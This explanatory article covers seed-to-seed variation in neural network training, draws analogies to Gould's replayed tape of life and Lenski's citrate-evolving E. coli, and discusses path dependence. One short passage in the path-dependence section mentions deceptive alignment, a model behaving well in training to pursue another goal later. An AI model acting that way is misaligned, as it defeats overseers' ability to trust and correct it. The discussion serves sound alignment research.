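# Run-to-run variation across random seeds and the contingency of what neural networks learn

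## What can differ between two identical training runs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. Chance enters this procedure at several points, so a developer who runs it twice gets two different networks. Researchers call the differences run-to-run variation. Many of these differences are trivial, but others concern what the network has learned. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether the history of life would end in the same place if it ran again from the same start, and these differences raise the same question about machine learning.

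Developers usually train a large network once, then test, study and release that network. Their findings may hold for any network the same procedure could have produced, or only for the one they trained.

A *run* is one complete execution of a training procedure, which produces one model. A *recipe* is everything the developer chooses and can repeat: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the objective, and the optimizer and its settings. A *random seed* is the number that fixes a run's pseudo-random choices. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) calls runs "identical" when they share the same data, algorithm and network. By this definition, identical runs can have different seeds, and they often produce models with different accuracy.

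### A training run, step by step

Training begins with initialization: the computer fills the network with small random numbers, and the network's output is noise. Then a loop starts. The computer takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs it through the network. A formula called the loss turns the network's errors on that batch into a single number, lower being better. The computer next works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

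new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient for that weight),

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch. Since each batch is only a sample of the data, each step follows a slightly noisy estimate of the best direction. Every so often the computer saves a copy of all the weights, a *checkpoint*, from which training can resume.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this process for a family of language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, that model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, code, mathematics and other sources. Pretraining took 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 33.5 million tokens, for a total of about 15.1 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint about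 every 250 steps. A shorter middle stage continued the same task on more carefully chosen data and longer documents. Then came post-training, which shapes how a model behaves in use. The team trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards success, then merged the copies into one and trained it on demonstrations. A model that has been pretrained but not post-trained is called a *base model*.

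In a run of this size, the loss sometimes jumps. The team usually responded by restarting from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times during pretraining they went back further. In the first of the two pretraining phases, 184 of the 267 loss spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. The finished model therefore comes only from the segments they kept, and a repeat of the recipe would be unlikely to need the same rewinds at the same steps.

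### Where chance enters, and what a seed controls

The initial weights have to be random. If all the neurons (the small computing units that the weights connect) in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same adjustments and stay copies of one another. Developers also shuffle the examples before dividing them into batches, so the order of the data is random. Many training recipes add dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each step to keep the network from depending on any one of them. Recipes for image models commonly include augmentation, which randomly flips and crops pictures to get more varied examples from a limited set.

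All four draw on a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is the same whenever the seed is reused. Researchers can therefore give each source its own seed and vary one while holding the others fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study of language models, reports on runs in which only initialization and data order were random, with five models of 300 million weights for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. Five models are too few to rank those figures, but either source alone was clearly enough to produce most of the spread.

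"Seed" can mean different things in different experiments, so its meaning needs checking in each one. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, and the spread in their scores doesn't include variation from data order.

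Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Graphics processors, the chips used for most training, split large sums among many cores, and in some operations the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

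In language models the problem arises mainly in the backward pass, which computes the gradient at each training step. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch, three of the library's four implementations of attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to each other) have a backward pass that is non-deterministic by default. Developers can often switch to a deterministic method, but it is usually slower. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a slowdown of around 15 percent for the library tested, and notes that developers can turn this kind of noise on or off but cannot seed it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote deterministic routines for large-scale training, partly because exact repetition makes it easier to find the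 numerical cause of a loss spike.

Whether a fixed seed gives the same model twice depends on the software and the chip. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), image classifiers came out the same every time when the separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation were all fixed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs matched exactly on a CPU, but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 steps. A similar effect may explain what happened in *K2-Horizon*, where the team resumed training ten times from one checkpoint after a loss spike. Six attempts reached step 199,538; five of them spiked there or within four steps, and one did not.

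### Why the data need not settle what a network learns

These differences matter little for the simplest models, because every path leads to the same result. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape where each location is one complete setting of the weights. Training is then a walk downhill. For a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, the usual loss gives a landscape with a single basin, so a well-run walk ends at the bottom from any starting point. The *loss landscape* of a deep network has many low places, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial weights (Raschka, 2024, *Machine Learning Q and AI*). Several can be equally low, which means only that the networks there fit the training data equally well.

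Two networks can fit the same data and still have learned different things. Suppose a developer trains a network to sort pictures into "circle" and "square", and in the training set every circle is red and every square is blue. Neither a network that sorts by shape nor one that sorts by colour makes any errors. Their loss is the same, so the data doesn't favour either rule, and adding more red circles and blue squares would not change this. The rules give different answers only on a picture such as a blue circle, which the network that sorts by shape would label a circle and the one that sorts by colour would label a square.

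The usual way of testing a network would miss this difference. Developers set aside part of their data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. These test cases are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Here they are also red circles and blue squares, so both networks score 100 percent. A set of blue circles and red squares is *out-of-distribution*, meaning it differs systematically from the training data. On that set, one network still scores 100 percent and the other scores zero.

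When the training data fit a colour rule and a shape rule equally well, the training recipe can still make one more likely to be learned. Colour is directly available in an image's pixel values, whereas a network has to combine many pixels to detect shape, so nearly every run might learn the colour rule. How often each rule appears across seeds has to be measured.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then replaced the yellow line with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow, but several showed no preference even though they still navigated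 well. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of the apparent preference for shape in some seeds was a preference for one colour channel. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either. When they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The fit is loose, and they allowed that at least one agent may have learned shape after all. But "colour" and "shape" were the experimenters' categories, and a test that sorted agents only by those two could not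 reveal that many had divided the problem up differently.

### Score, behaviour and internal computation

Two models trained with different seeds can differ in several ways, one of which is their score on a standard test. In image classification, scores often vary very little. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best and worst seeds were less than two points apart. But when Pham and colleagues trained a small digit-reading network 16 times, four of the runs failed to learn and ended below 20 percent, while the best reached 99. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds on several benchmarks for models with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed, although some measures stayed fairly stable.

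Models with nearly the same accuracy can also give different answers on individual inputs. Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers that were each about 90 percent accurate, with accuracy varying by roughly a quarter of a percentage point between runs. Any two of them disagreed on about 10.7 percent of the test images. This figure would have been zero if the models had all made the same mistakes, and about 20 percent if no two had ever erred on the same image. The test images were in-distribution. Disagreement can be far greater on new kinds of input, as the blue circles show, and the standard score does not reveal it.

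The networks may also differ in how they arrive at an answer. Researchers study this by looking for *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such work, defines a circuit more exactly as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components of the network or features it represents and whose edges are the flow of information between them. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a full explanation identifies both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network it is carried out. Two networks may follow the same algorithm in different places, which is a minor difference for most purposes, or they may follow different algorithms.

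If two networks get different scores on the same test, they must have answered some question differently, and if they answer differently, their computations differ. But networks can answer differently and still get the same score, or compute differently and still give the same answers. In the picture-sorting example, one network might check for red and another for the absence of blue. They would agree on every training picture and on the blue circle, so an experimenter who tested only those pictures would count them as the same, even though they would answer differently on a green circle. Other internal differences might never show in any answer.

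### Randomness in the model's answers

Language models have another source of randomness that is easy to confuse with variation between training runs. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually samples from those probabilities, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, a commercial service may give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines traced this mainly to the server's changing load, which affects how many requests it processes together and therefore the order in which it adds numbers.

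Suppose a language model, asked about a blue circle, answers "circle" seven times in ten. That rate describes only one set of weights. Other runs of the same recipe might all produce models that answer this way, or seven in ten might produce a model that always says "circle" and the other three a model that never does. Distinguishing these cases requires more training runs, because repeating the question to one model only measures that model's rate. Randomness in a model's answers can also cause differences between runs during reinforcement learning, because training scores the answers the model happens to sample and uses those scores to change its weights.

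Repeating a training run with different seeds is expensive. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the experiments on 3-billion-weight models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and the cost limited most configurations to a single run. Only the configuration most important to the conclusions was run with three seeds.

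## Gould's thought experiment and three senses of contingency

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some point in the distant past, erasing everything recorded since, and letting it play again. He expected any replay to turn out radically different, almost certainly without anything like human intelligence. He lamented that nobody could perform the experiment, although biologists have since carried out small replays in the laboratory, as Blount and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. A developer with enough money can also repeat a neural network's training run.

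Gould's main case was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Many had body plans unlike those of any living animal, and most of their lineages died out. Gould thought that one surviving lineage was that of *Pikaia*, the earliest known chordate at the time (the group that includes all vertebrates). If the survivors were better adapted, the same lineages would survive a replay. Gould suspected that survival was closer to a lottery among equally well-adapted forms, in which *Pikaia* could easily have lost, and then there would have been no fish, birds or people. Later finds suggest that Cambrian animals were less varied than he believed, and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has argued that something like humans was bound to evolve, but the thought experiment is useful whoever is right about the Cambrian.

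### Two ways to rewind the tape

In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) noticed that Gould had described two different experiments, and drew a separate sense of contingency from each. In some passages the tape starts again "from an identical starting point". In others a detail is changed first. "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", Gould wrote, and evolution takes another course.

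In the identical replay, the same ancestors go back into the same environment, and different descendants may still evolve. Beatty calls this the *unpredictability* sense of contingency, though he did not mean that the outcome has no explanation. Mutations arise by chance, and their order affects which later ones are useful, so natural selection in a given environment is not enough to guarantee one result. McConwell and Currie report in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that the philosopher Derek Turner prefers the term "causal insufficiency", because "unpredictability" suggests a limit on human knowledge. His caution applies to neural networks too, since a skill that appears in every run is not contingent in Beatty's sense, even if researchers failed to foresee it.

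The altered replay illustrates contingency as *causal dependence*, meaning that the outcome would have been different if some earlier state had been different. An outcome can have causes without being contingent in this sense. Beatty's example is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position does not depend on where it started. Training a linear model works the same way because the loss has a single basin. Gould thought evolution did depend on its starting point. Neither whales nor fish have legs, and it is clear enough why, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis. Selection acted on different bodies in the two lineages and has not erased the difference.

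The two senses are compatible, and Beatty combined them by defining a sequence of events as contingent when its earlier states are necessary (or "strongly necessary") for the outcome but not sufficient.

The choice of replay affects what an experimenter can learn. In a later blog post, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* (2017), Beatty defended the identical version as the better reading of Gould, whose own replay begins with all the Burgess animals still alive. Starting the tape with *Pikaia* already dead would show how much depended on *Pikaia*, but not whether its survival was luck. Researchers who study the insides of networks face the same choice. Disabling a circuit in a trained network can show that a skill depends on that circuit, but not whether another run would have formed the circuit.

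### Path dependence and chance sorting

Neither replay covers what happens while the tape is running. Eric Desjardins, a philosopher of biology, studied this in his doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), and in later papers. He held that a process retains information about its past only if it can end in different ways and its ending depends on what came before. In *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, Ereshefsky (2014) explains Desjardins's distinction between two forms of such dependence. In the first, the outcome depends almost entirely on the initial conditions. For example, the chance that a person exposed at Chernobyl will die of radiation depends largely on the dose. In the second, a *path-dependent* process, events along the way and their order also change the probability of the outcome.

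Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* redraws one of Desjardins's diagrams, a branching tree with two possible outcomes. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5 at the start, and the probabilities shift at the first fork. Suppose that going left raises the chance of one outcome to 0.8 and going right lowers it to 0.2. Someone who has seen which way the process went at the first fork can then predict the outcome correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who knows only the starting point.

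Beatty had denied that Gould tied contingency to chance processes such as genetic drift, but Turner reads Gould's contingency as mainly chance at the level of whole species. Some species survive and branch while others die out, and this sorting is unbiased when their traits don't affect which ones survive and branch. The Burgess lottery is an example, and it involves both of Beatty's senses of contingency, since the winners could have been different and everything later depended on which ones won. Turner also thought that the experiments and field studies biologists had offered as tests of Gould had not tested this idea.

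Something similar can happen in machine learning when a developer trains five models with different seeds and releases the one with the best test score. For a trait unrelated to the score, such as whether a model sorts blue circles by colour or by shape, the choice is a lottery. Training itself is less clearly a lottery, because if colour is easier for networks to learn, training is biased towards sorting by colour even though the loss favours neither rule.

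McConwell and Currie add that the source of the contingency matters. Gould wanted to show that natural selection cannot explain the large patterns of evolution. To do that, he needed a source of contingency outside selection, because selection can itself produce contingent results. Similarly, a seed study that changes every source of randomness at once can show that outcomes vary, but not whether the initial weights or the order of the data caused the variation.

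### The three senses as probabilities

Each sense of contingency can be stated as a claim about the probability of an outcome O that a trained network either has or lacks, such as sorting pictures by colour.

Unpredictability means that the same start can lead to different outcomes. Let P(O | recipe) be the share of all possible runs of a training recipe that end in outcome O. O is contingent in this sense when that share is neither 0 nor 1. Researchers estimate the share by training networks with many different seeds. If 70 out of 100 networks learn to sort by colour, the estimate for that outcome is 0.7.

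Wong defines evolutionary contingency in much this way, as a probability strictly between 0 and 1 within a stated range of scenarios. This definition makes contingency a matter of degree, which is often unclear in ordinary usage. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, observes that a contingent event is at minimum one that could have been otherwise, but that in discussions of evolution the word also has "a whiff of improbability". An outcome shared by 95 percent of runs and one shared by 2 percent are both contingent in the minimal sense, so giving the percentage is more informative than calling the outcome contingent.

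The stated range matters because of an old puzzle about identical replays. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an identical start should give an identical result, and Wong leaves open why chance mutations would differ the second time. The puzzle doesn't arise with neural networks because the experimenter decides what counts as the start. An outcome might have a probability of 0.7 given the recipe alone and 0.95 given the recipe and a particular set of initial weights. If every seed is fixed and there are no differences in rounding, training always produces the same model, so the probability is 0 or 1.

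Causal dependence compares two probabilities, P(O | A) and P(O | A′), where A is an early event in training and A′ is a changed version of it. For example, A′ might add a few blue circles to the first thousand batches. If 70 percent of runs learn the colour rule without the circles and 20 percent learn it with them, adding them lowered the probability by 50 percentage points.

To describe path dependence, let p(t) be the probability of O given everything that has happened up to step t. Before the run begins, p(0) is P(O | recipe), and by the end p is 0 or 1 because the outcome is known. If p jumps as soon as the computer draws the initial weights and hardly changes afterwards, the outcome depends on initial conditions in Desjardins's sense. If p changes gradually or suddenly as the network trains on successive batches, events along the way are deciding the outcome. Averaged over all runs,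 p(t) must equal p(0), so whenever it rises in some runs it falls in others, as in the tree where 0.5 splits into 0.8 and 0.2.

These quantities can diverge. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) illustrates several kinds of process with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest, somebody draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The colour of the thousandth ball is unpredictable, but no earlier draw affects it. A training outcome that depended only on the last few batches would be similar. Outcomes would vary widely across seeds, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run would not help predict how that run would end.

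An outcome can also depend on an earlier event and still be nearly certain. Wong adapts an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which a bowl has two hollows at the bottom. A marble released on the left rolls into the left hollow, and one released on the right rolls into the right. If a right-handed person always releases the marble on the right, it lands in the right hollow every time, even though releasing it on the left would have changed the result.

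History may affect the intermediate stages of a process without affecting its outcome. In another of Page's urns, each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour. A run of reds adds blue balls, which makes blue more likely next, so the mixture always returns to half and half. Two networks might likewise learn the same skills in a different order and finish alike. Comparing them halfway through training would reveal real but temporary differences.

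### A worked example: the Pólya urn

A Pólya urn shows all three kinds of contingency. It starts with one red ball and one blue. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red.

After four draws there may have been anywhere from zero to four reds. The chance of three reds followed by a blue is

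1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

If the blue comes first, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. The blue can come in any of four positions, so the chance of three reds in some order is 4/20, or 1/5. The other four possible counts of red also have a chance of 1/5 each. For any number of draws, every count of reds is equally likely. As the urn fills up, its share of red settles towards a value that, before the first draw, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the outcome is very hard to predict at the start.

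Suppose that eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn then holds nine red balls and three blue, a red share of 9/12 = 0.75. This is also the expected final share, because each draw leaves the share unchanged on average. The next draw, for example, raises it to 10/13 with probability 0.75 and lowers it to 9/13 with probability 0.25, which averages to 0.75. The probability that red ends up in the majority has risen from 0.5 to about 0.97, so ten draws have nearly settled which colour wins, although the exact share is still open.

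The effect of interfering also depends on when it happens. Adding an extra red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 0.50 to 0.67. Adding it after the ten draws above raises the expected share only from 0.75 to 0.77, and adding it once the urn holds 750 red balls and 250 blue barely changes the expected share. Red's current share is 0.75 in both of the later urns, so one cannot tell from the share alone how easily the outcome could still change.

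The urn may be simpler than training, because only the numbers of red and blue draws matter, not their order. Page calls this "phat dependence" and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter. The broader usage, in which any events along the way can change the probabilities, covers both. One reason to expect order to matter in networks is that a network makes few errors once it has learned to tell circles from squares by colour, so the gradient is small and there is little pressure to learn shape. If it had learned shape first, it might never have learned to use colour.

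### Path dependence in machine learning

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) brought the term "path dependence" into discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An inductive bias is a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hebbar and Hubinger defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and described what extremely high and extremely low path dependence would look like.

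| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Early circuits vary from run to run and strongly affect the final model | Runs and similar recipes give consistent results, whatever the order of learning |
| Late in training | High-level properties stay roughly constant, so a test midway predicts them | High-level properties often change drastically |
| Early circuits | They survive in the final model | New circuits often replace them |
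| Predicting the result | Requires working through what the network learns, stage by stage | A general rule, such as a preference for small circuits, might nearly suffice |

High path dependence would make some safety problems easier and others harder. Suppose researchers can check whether a model answers questions honestly, but only while it is still fairly simple. If its early circuits persist, the result has a good chance of still holding when the model is more capable, and a correction made early may last. If later training replaces those circuits, the check is out of date. With high path dependence, however, a second laboratory that copied a safe recipe with slightly different details might get a model that behaves differently. High path dependence would also undermine any plan that relies on training to find, for example, the smallest circuit that does the job, because the network might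 never pass through the stages that lead there.

Hebbar and Hubinger were also interested in *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later. Arguments about how likely this is often assume either high or low path dependence, and Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which assumption is closer to the truth.

Hebbar and Hubinger's definition combines several properties that they suspected, without proof, tend to occur together. These include variation between seeds, which is unpredictability; sensitivity to small changes in the recipe, which is causal dependence; and how well a model's state midway through training predicts its final state, which concerns p(t). They acknowledged that these properties could vary separately, and asked in particular whether consistency over time within a run really goes with inconsistency between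 runs. It doesn't always have to. For example, both kinds of consistency would be high if every network learned the colour rule in its first hundred steps and kept it, and both would be low if the last few batches determined the rule.

In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk argued that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, and that developers might be able to choose between them. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also pointed out that low path dependence is harder to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs, while a single clear difference is enough to show high path dependence.

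### When every seed agrees and a nudge still changes the result

Another reader of the post offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, since training results replicate so well. A different commenter argued against this with a small network that draws a boundary between two groups of points. The commenter trained it with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network learned a boundary that training without the penalty from the start had not produced, and kept it for at least 5,000 more steps.

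The commenter argued that near-perfect agreement between seeds is compatible with this kind of sensitivity. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same end state, a simple intervention early in training could still send the network to a different one. The reader who had offered the bet accepted that this was very probably possible, but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference in the runs that training actually produces.

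They disagreed mainly about the meaning of a word. In the terms above, the outcome has almost no unpredictability but a good deal of causal dependence, like the marble in the bowl with two hollows. Changing the seed changes where the marble is released, but only within the usual range on the right-hand side. One toy network is weak evidence about how often large models behave this way, but it does show that replication across seeds cannot rule out such dependence.

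Hebbar and Hubinger described how a network would respond to pushes if such a landscape had stable end states. A weak push would wear off as further training returned the network to its original course, while a strong enough push would carry it permanently over the ridge. The effects of many pushes would be *bimodal*, clustering around two separate values with few results in between. A researcher who tried one weak push and saw it fade could wrongly conclude that only one end state was possible.

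If 100 seeds all give the same outcome, a researcher can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of runs of that recipe would end differently. This is useful to a developer who plans to run the recipe again unchanged. The estimate does not apply to a run with an extra penalty in the first 100 steps, or with a different set of examples at the start, because these are different recipes. Training another thousand seeds would tighten the 3 percent bound but would not show what happens when the recipe changes. To find out what a change does, researchers have to train several seeds with it and several without it, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for its effect.

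## Replay experiments in biology as a model for seed studies

Biologists can run a small version of Gould's experiment with bacteria, which multiply several times a day and survive freezing. They can keep frozen samples of earlier generations and restart evolution from any of them. Blount et al. divide laboratory experiments on contingency into three designs, each of which has a counterpart in the study of neural networks.

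In a *parallel replay* experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions, and the experimenter compares the results. The counterpart for neural networks is a many-seed study, in which researchers run one training recipe repeatedly and change only the seed. The match is inexact because the bacterial populations usually descend from a single cell and so start out genetically the same, whereas a new seed usually gives a network new initial weights. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the order of the data would be a closer match.

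In an *analytic replay* experiment, researchers restart one population from samples frozen at different times and count how often an outcome evolves again from each. If it evolves much more often from late samples than from early ones, something that happened in between made it more likely. The fraction of replays from time t that produce the outcome is an estimate of p(t), the probability of the outcome given everything that happened up to t. For a neural network, the frozen samples are checkpoints, from which researchers resume training with different batches.

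In a *historical difference* experiment, populations first acquire different histories and then all evolve in the same new environment. The experimenter checks whether the earlier differences persist. The corresponding training study would pretrain several language models separately and then put them all through the same post-training.

Blount et al. surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 14 used historical difference experiments, and 5 used analytic replays (a few used more than one design). Blount et al. picked the studies for variety, so the survey illustrates what can happen but cannot be used to estimate how often evolution repeats itself.

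### Twelve populations of one bacterium

The best-studied parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each population lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.67 generations. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. By the time of the review, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

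In many respects all twelve evolved the same way. They grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells and much higher *fitness*, which biologists measure by growing two strains together and seeing which one becomes more common. Many of the populations have mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same change in the DNA. Whether evolution repeated itself therefore depends on what one compares. In the studies that Blount et al. surveyed, replicates tended to be most alike in fitness, less alike in other traits and least alike in genetic changes.

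Replicates with similar fitness in their own environment also often performed differently in others. Most of Lenski's populations are about equally fit in the glucose broth, but their fitness varies considerably on other foods. Selection acted only on how well the bacteria did in the flask, and the mutations that helped them there had side effects that affected fitness only when the food changed. Similarly, the networks that sort red circles from blue squares score equally in-distribution but give different answers on a blue circle. Biologists probably miss many such differences, because measuring traits is slow and expensive, and most studies have examined only a few traits in a few environments.

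Some differences are much larger. In one experiment in the survey, five populations of algae evolved under raised carbon dioxide and adapted in two very different ways.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

Lenski's broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can use citrate as food only when there is no oxygen, because otherwise it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. The flasks contain oxygen, so the bacteria could not eat the citrate at first. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven because its population, called Ara-3, had evolved the ability to eat citrate with oxygen present. None of the other populations had done so by the time of the review.

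Zachary Blount, who joined the laboratory as a graduate student the following year, writes in American Scientist (2017) that he and Lenski considered two explanations. Ara-3 might have had one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or the trait might have required several mutations, the earlier of which gave no access to citrate by themselves. Selection for eating citrate could not have favored those earlier mutations, so Ara-3 would have acquired them by accident or for other reasons.

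The explanations predict different results from an analytic replay. If a single rare mutation was enough, replays should succeed about equally rarely from every starting date. If success also depended on earlier mutations, replays from late samples should succeed more often than replays from early ones.

Blount restarted Ara-3 from samples taken at 16 points in its history and ran thousands of replays, typically 200 or more from each starting generation. The work took nearly three years and used more than 40 trillion cells. The trait evolved again 17 times, always from samples of generation 20,000 or later. If a quarter of the replays had started before generation 20,000, and the starting generation made no difference, the chance of all 17 successes coming from the later samples would be 0.75¹⁷, which is less than 1 percent.

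Blount's (2011) dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate-eating mutants among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among another 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones (strains that each descend from one cell) from the first 15,000 generations. The reasoning that gives a 3 percent bound after 100 unanimous seeds puts the ancestor's rate of such mutations below about one in 2.8 trillion.

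The mutation that finally produced the trait occurred around generation 31,000. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of the citrate transporter gene under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The cells used citrate poorly at first, but their descendants gained further mutations that improved this and had taken over the flask by generation 33,000.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that Ara-3 had not been getting steadily closer to the trait. They inserted the switched-on transporter gene into strains from across Ara-3's history and grew each modified strain in competition with a matching strain that lacked it. In the strain where the trait had evolved, the gene raised fitness by a little over 2 percent. In the original ancestor it raised fitness by about 1 percent, which is near the limit of what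 the test can detect. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. Leon and colleagues examined two of these five more closely and found that they took much longer to start growing in fresh broth.

Eating citrate was therefore probably a slight advantage at first, became a handicap in many of the strains that followed, and later became an advantage again. Leon and colleagues attribute the early failure to competition from mutations for growing on glucose, which brought much larger gains in the early generations. A strain with a 1 percent advantage would have died out before it could improve its use of citrate. By generation 31,000, adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for such a strain to survive.

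Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, engineered an early mutation that helps at first but gets in the way later. They deleted a gene that *E. coli* needs to form a film at the surface of a liquid. Forming the film uses energy, and strains without the gene initially outcompeted normal ones. They then let both kinds evolve for 91 days, with six populations of each in well-mixed flasks and six of each in tubes, where the surface has more oxygen than the liquid below.

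In the tubes, the populations without the gene gained only about 4 percent in fitness over their ancestor, which is within measurement error. The other three groups gained between 29 and 40 percent. An early change can therefore limit later adaptation in one environment but not in another. Patton and colleagues detected this causal dependence by changing the starting point, which a seed study does not do.

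### The dispute over direct selection

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that the citrate trait was contingent, restating a case they first made with a colleague in 2016. When they gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate-eating mutants appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They also followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh broth after a week instead of a day, and mutants appeared after one or two transfers. The genetic changes were of the same type as in Ara-3.

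Minnich and Hovde attribute the long delay in Lenski's flasks to his daily transfers. Cells with extra copies of the transporter gene arise often but easily lose the copies, and a daily transfer gives them little time to benefit from citrate after the glucose runs out. Minnich and Hovde also point to his choice of strain, *E. coli* B, which has a defect in a gene involved in taking up succinate, a substance that cells export in exchange for citrate. B therefore needs an extra mutation to make full use of citrate, while another common strain, K-12, does not. The two argue that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have gained the trait quickly.

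According to Minnich and Hovde, Lenski and others replied that these experiments are irrelevant to how the trait arose in the long-term experiment. Blount et al. likewise note that obtaining the additional mutants took prolonged, intense selection focused on that ability.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each claim states its conditions. The probability of the trait can be low for strain B with glucose and daily transfers, and close to 1 for bacteria whose only food is citrate. The fast results show that the trait is not especially hard for *E. coli* to evolve generally, but they don't explain why late samples of Ara-3 produced it 17 times in Blount's replays and early ones never did. Similarly, a skill might appear in every run of a training recipe that rewards it directly, and in very few runs of one that rewards it only as a by-product.

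### Adaptation, chance and history

A historical difference experiment can measure how much a population's past affects its later evolution. In an early example that Blount et al. describe, Travisano and colleagues (1995) took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The clones differed widely in fitness on maltose, but their descendants' fitness quickly became much more similar.

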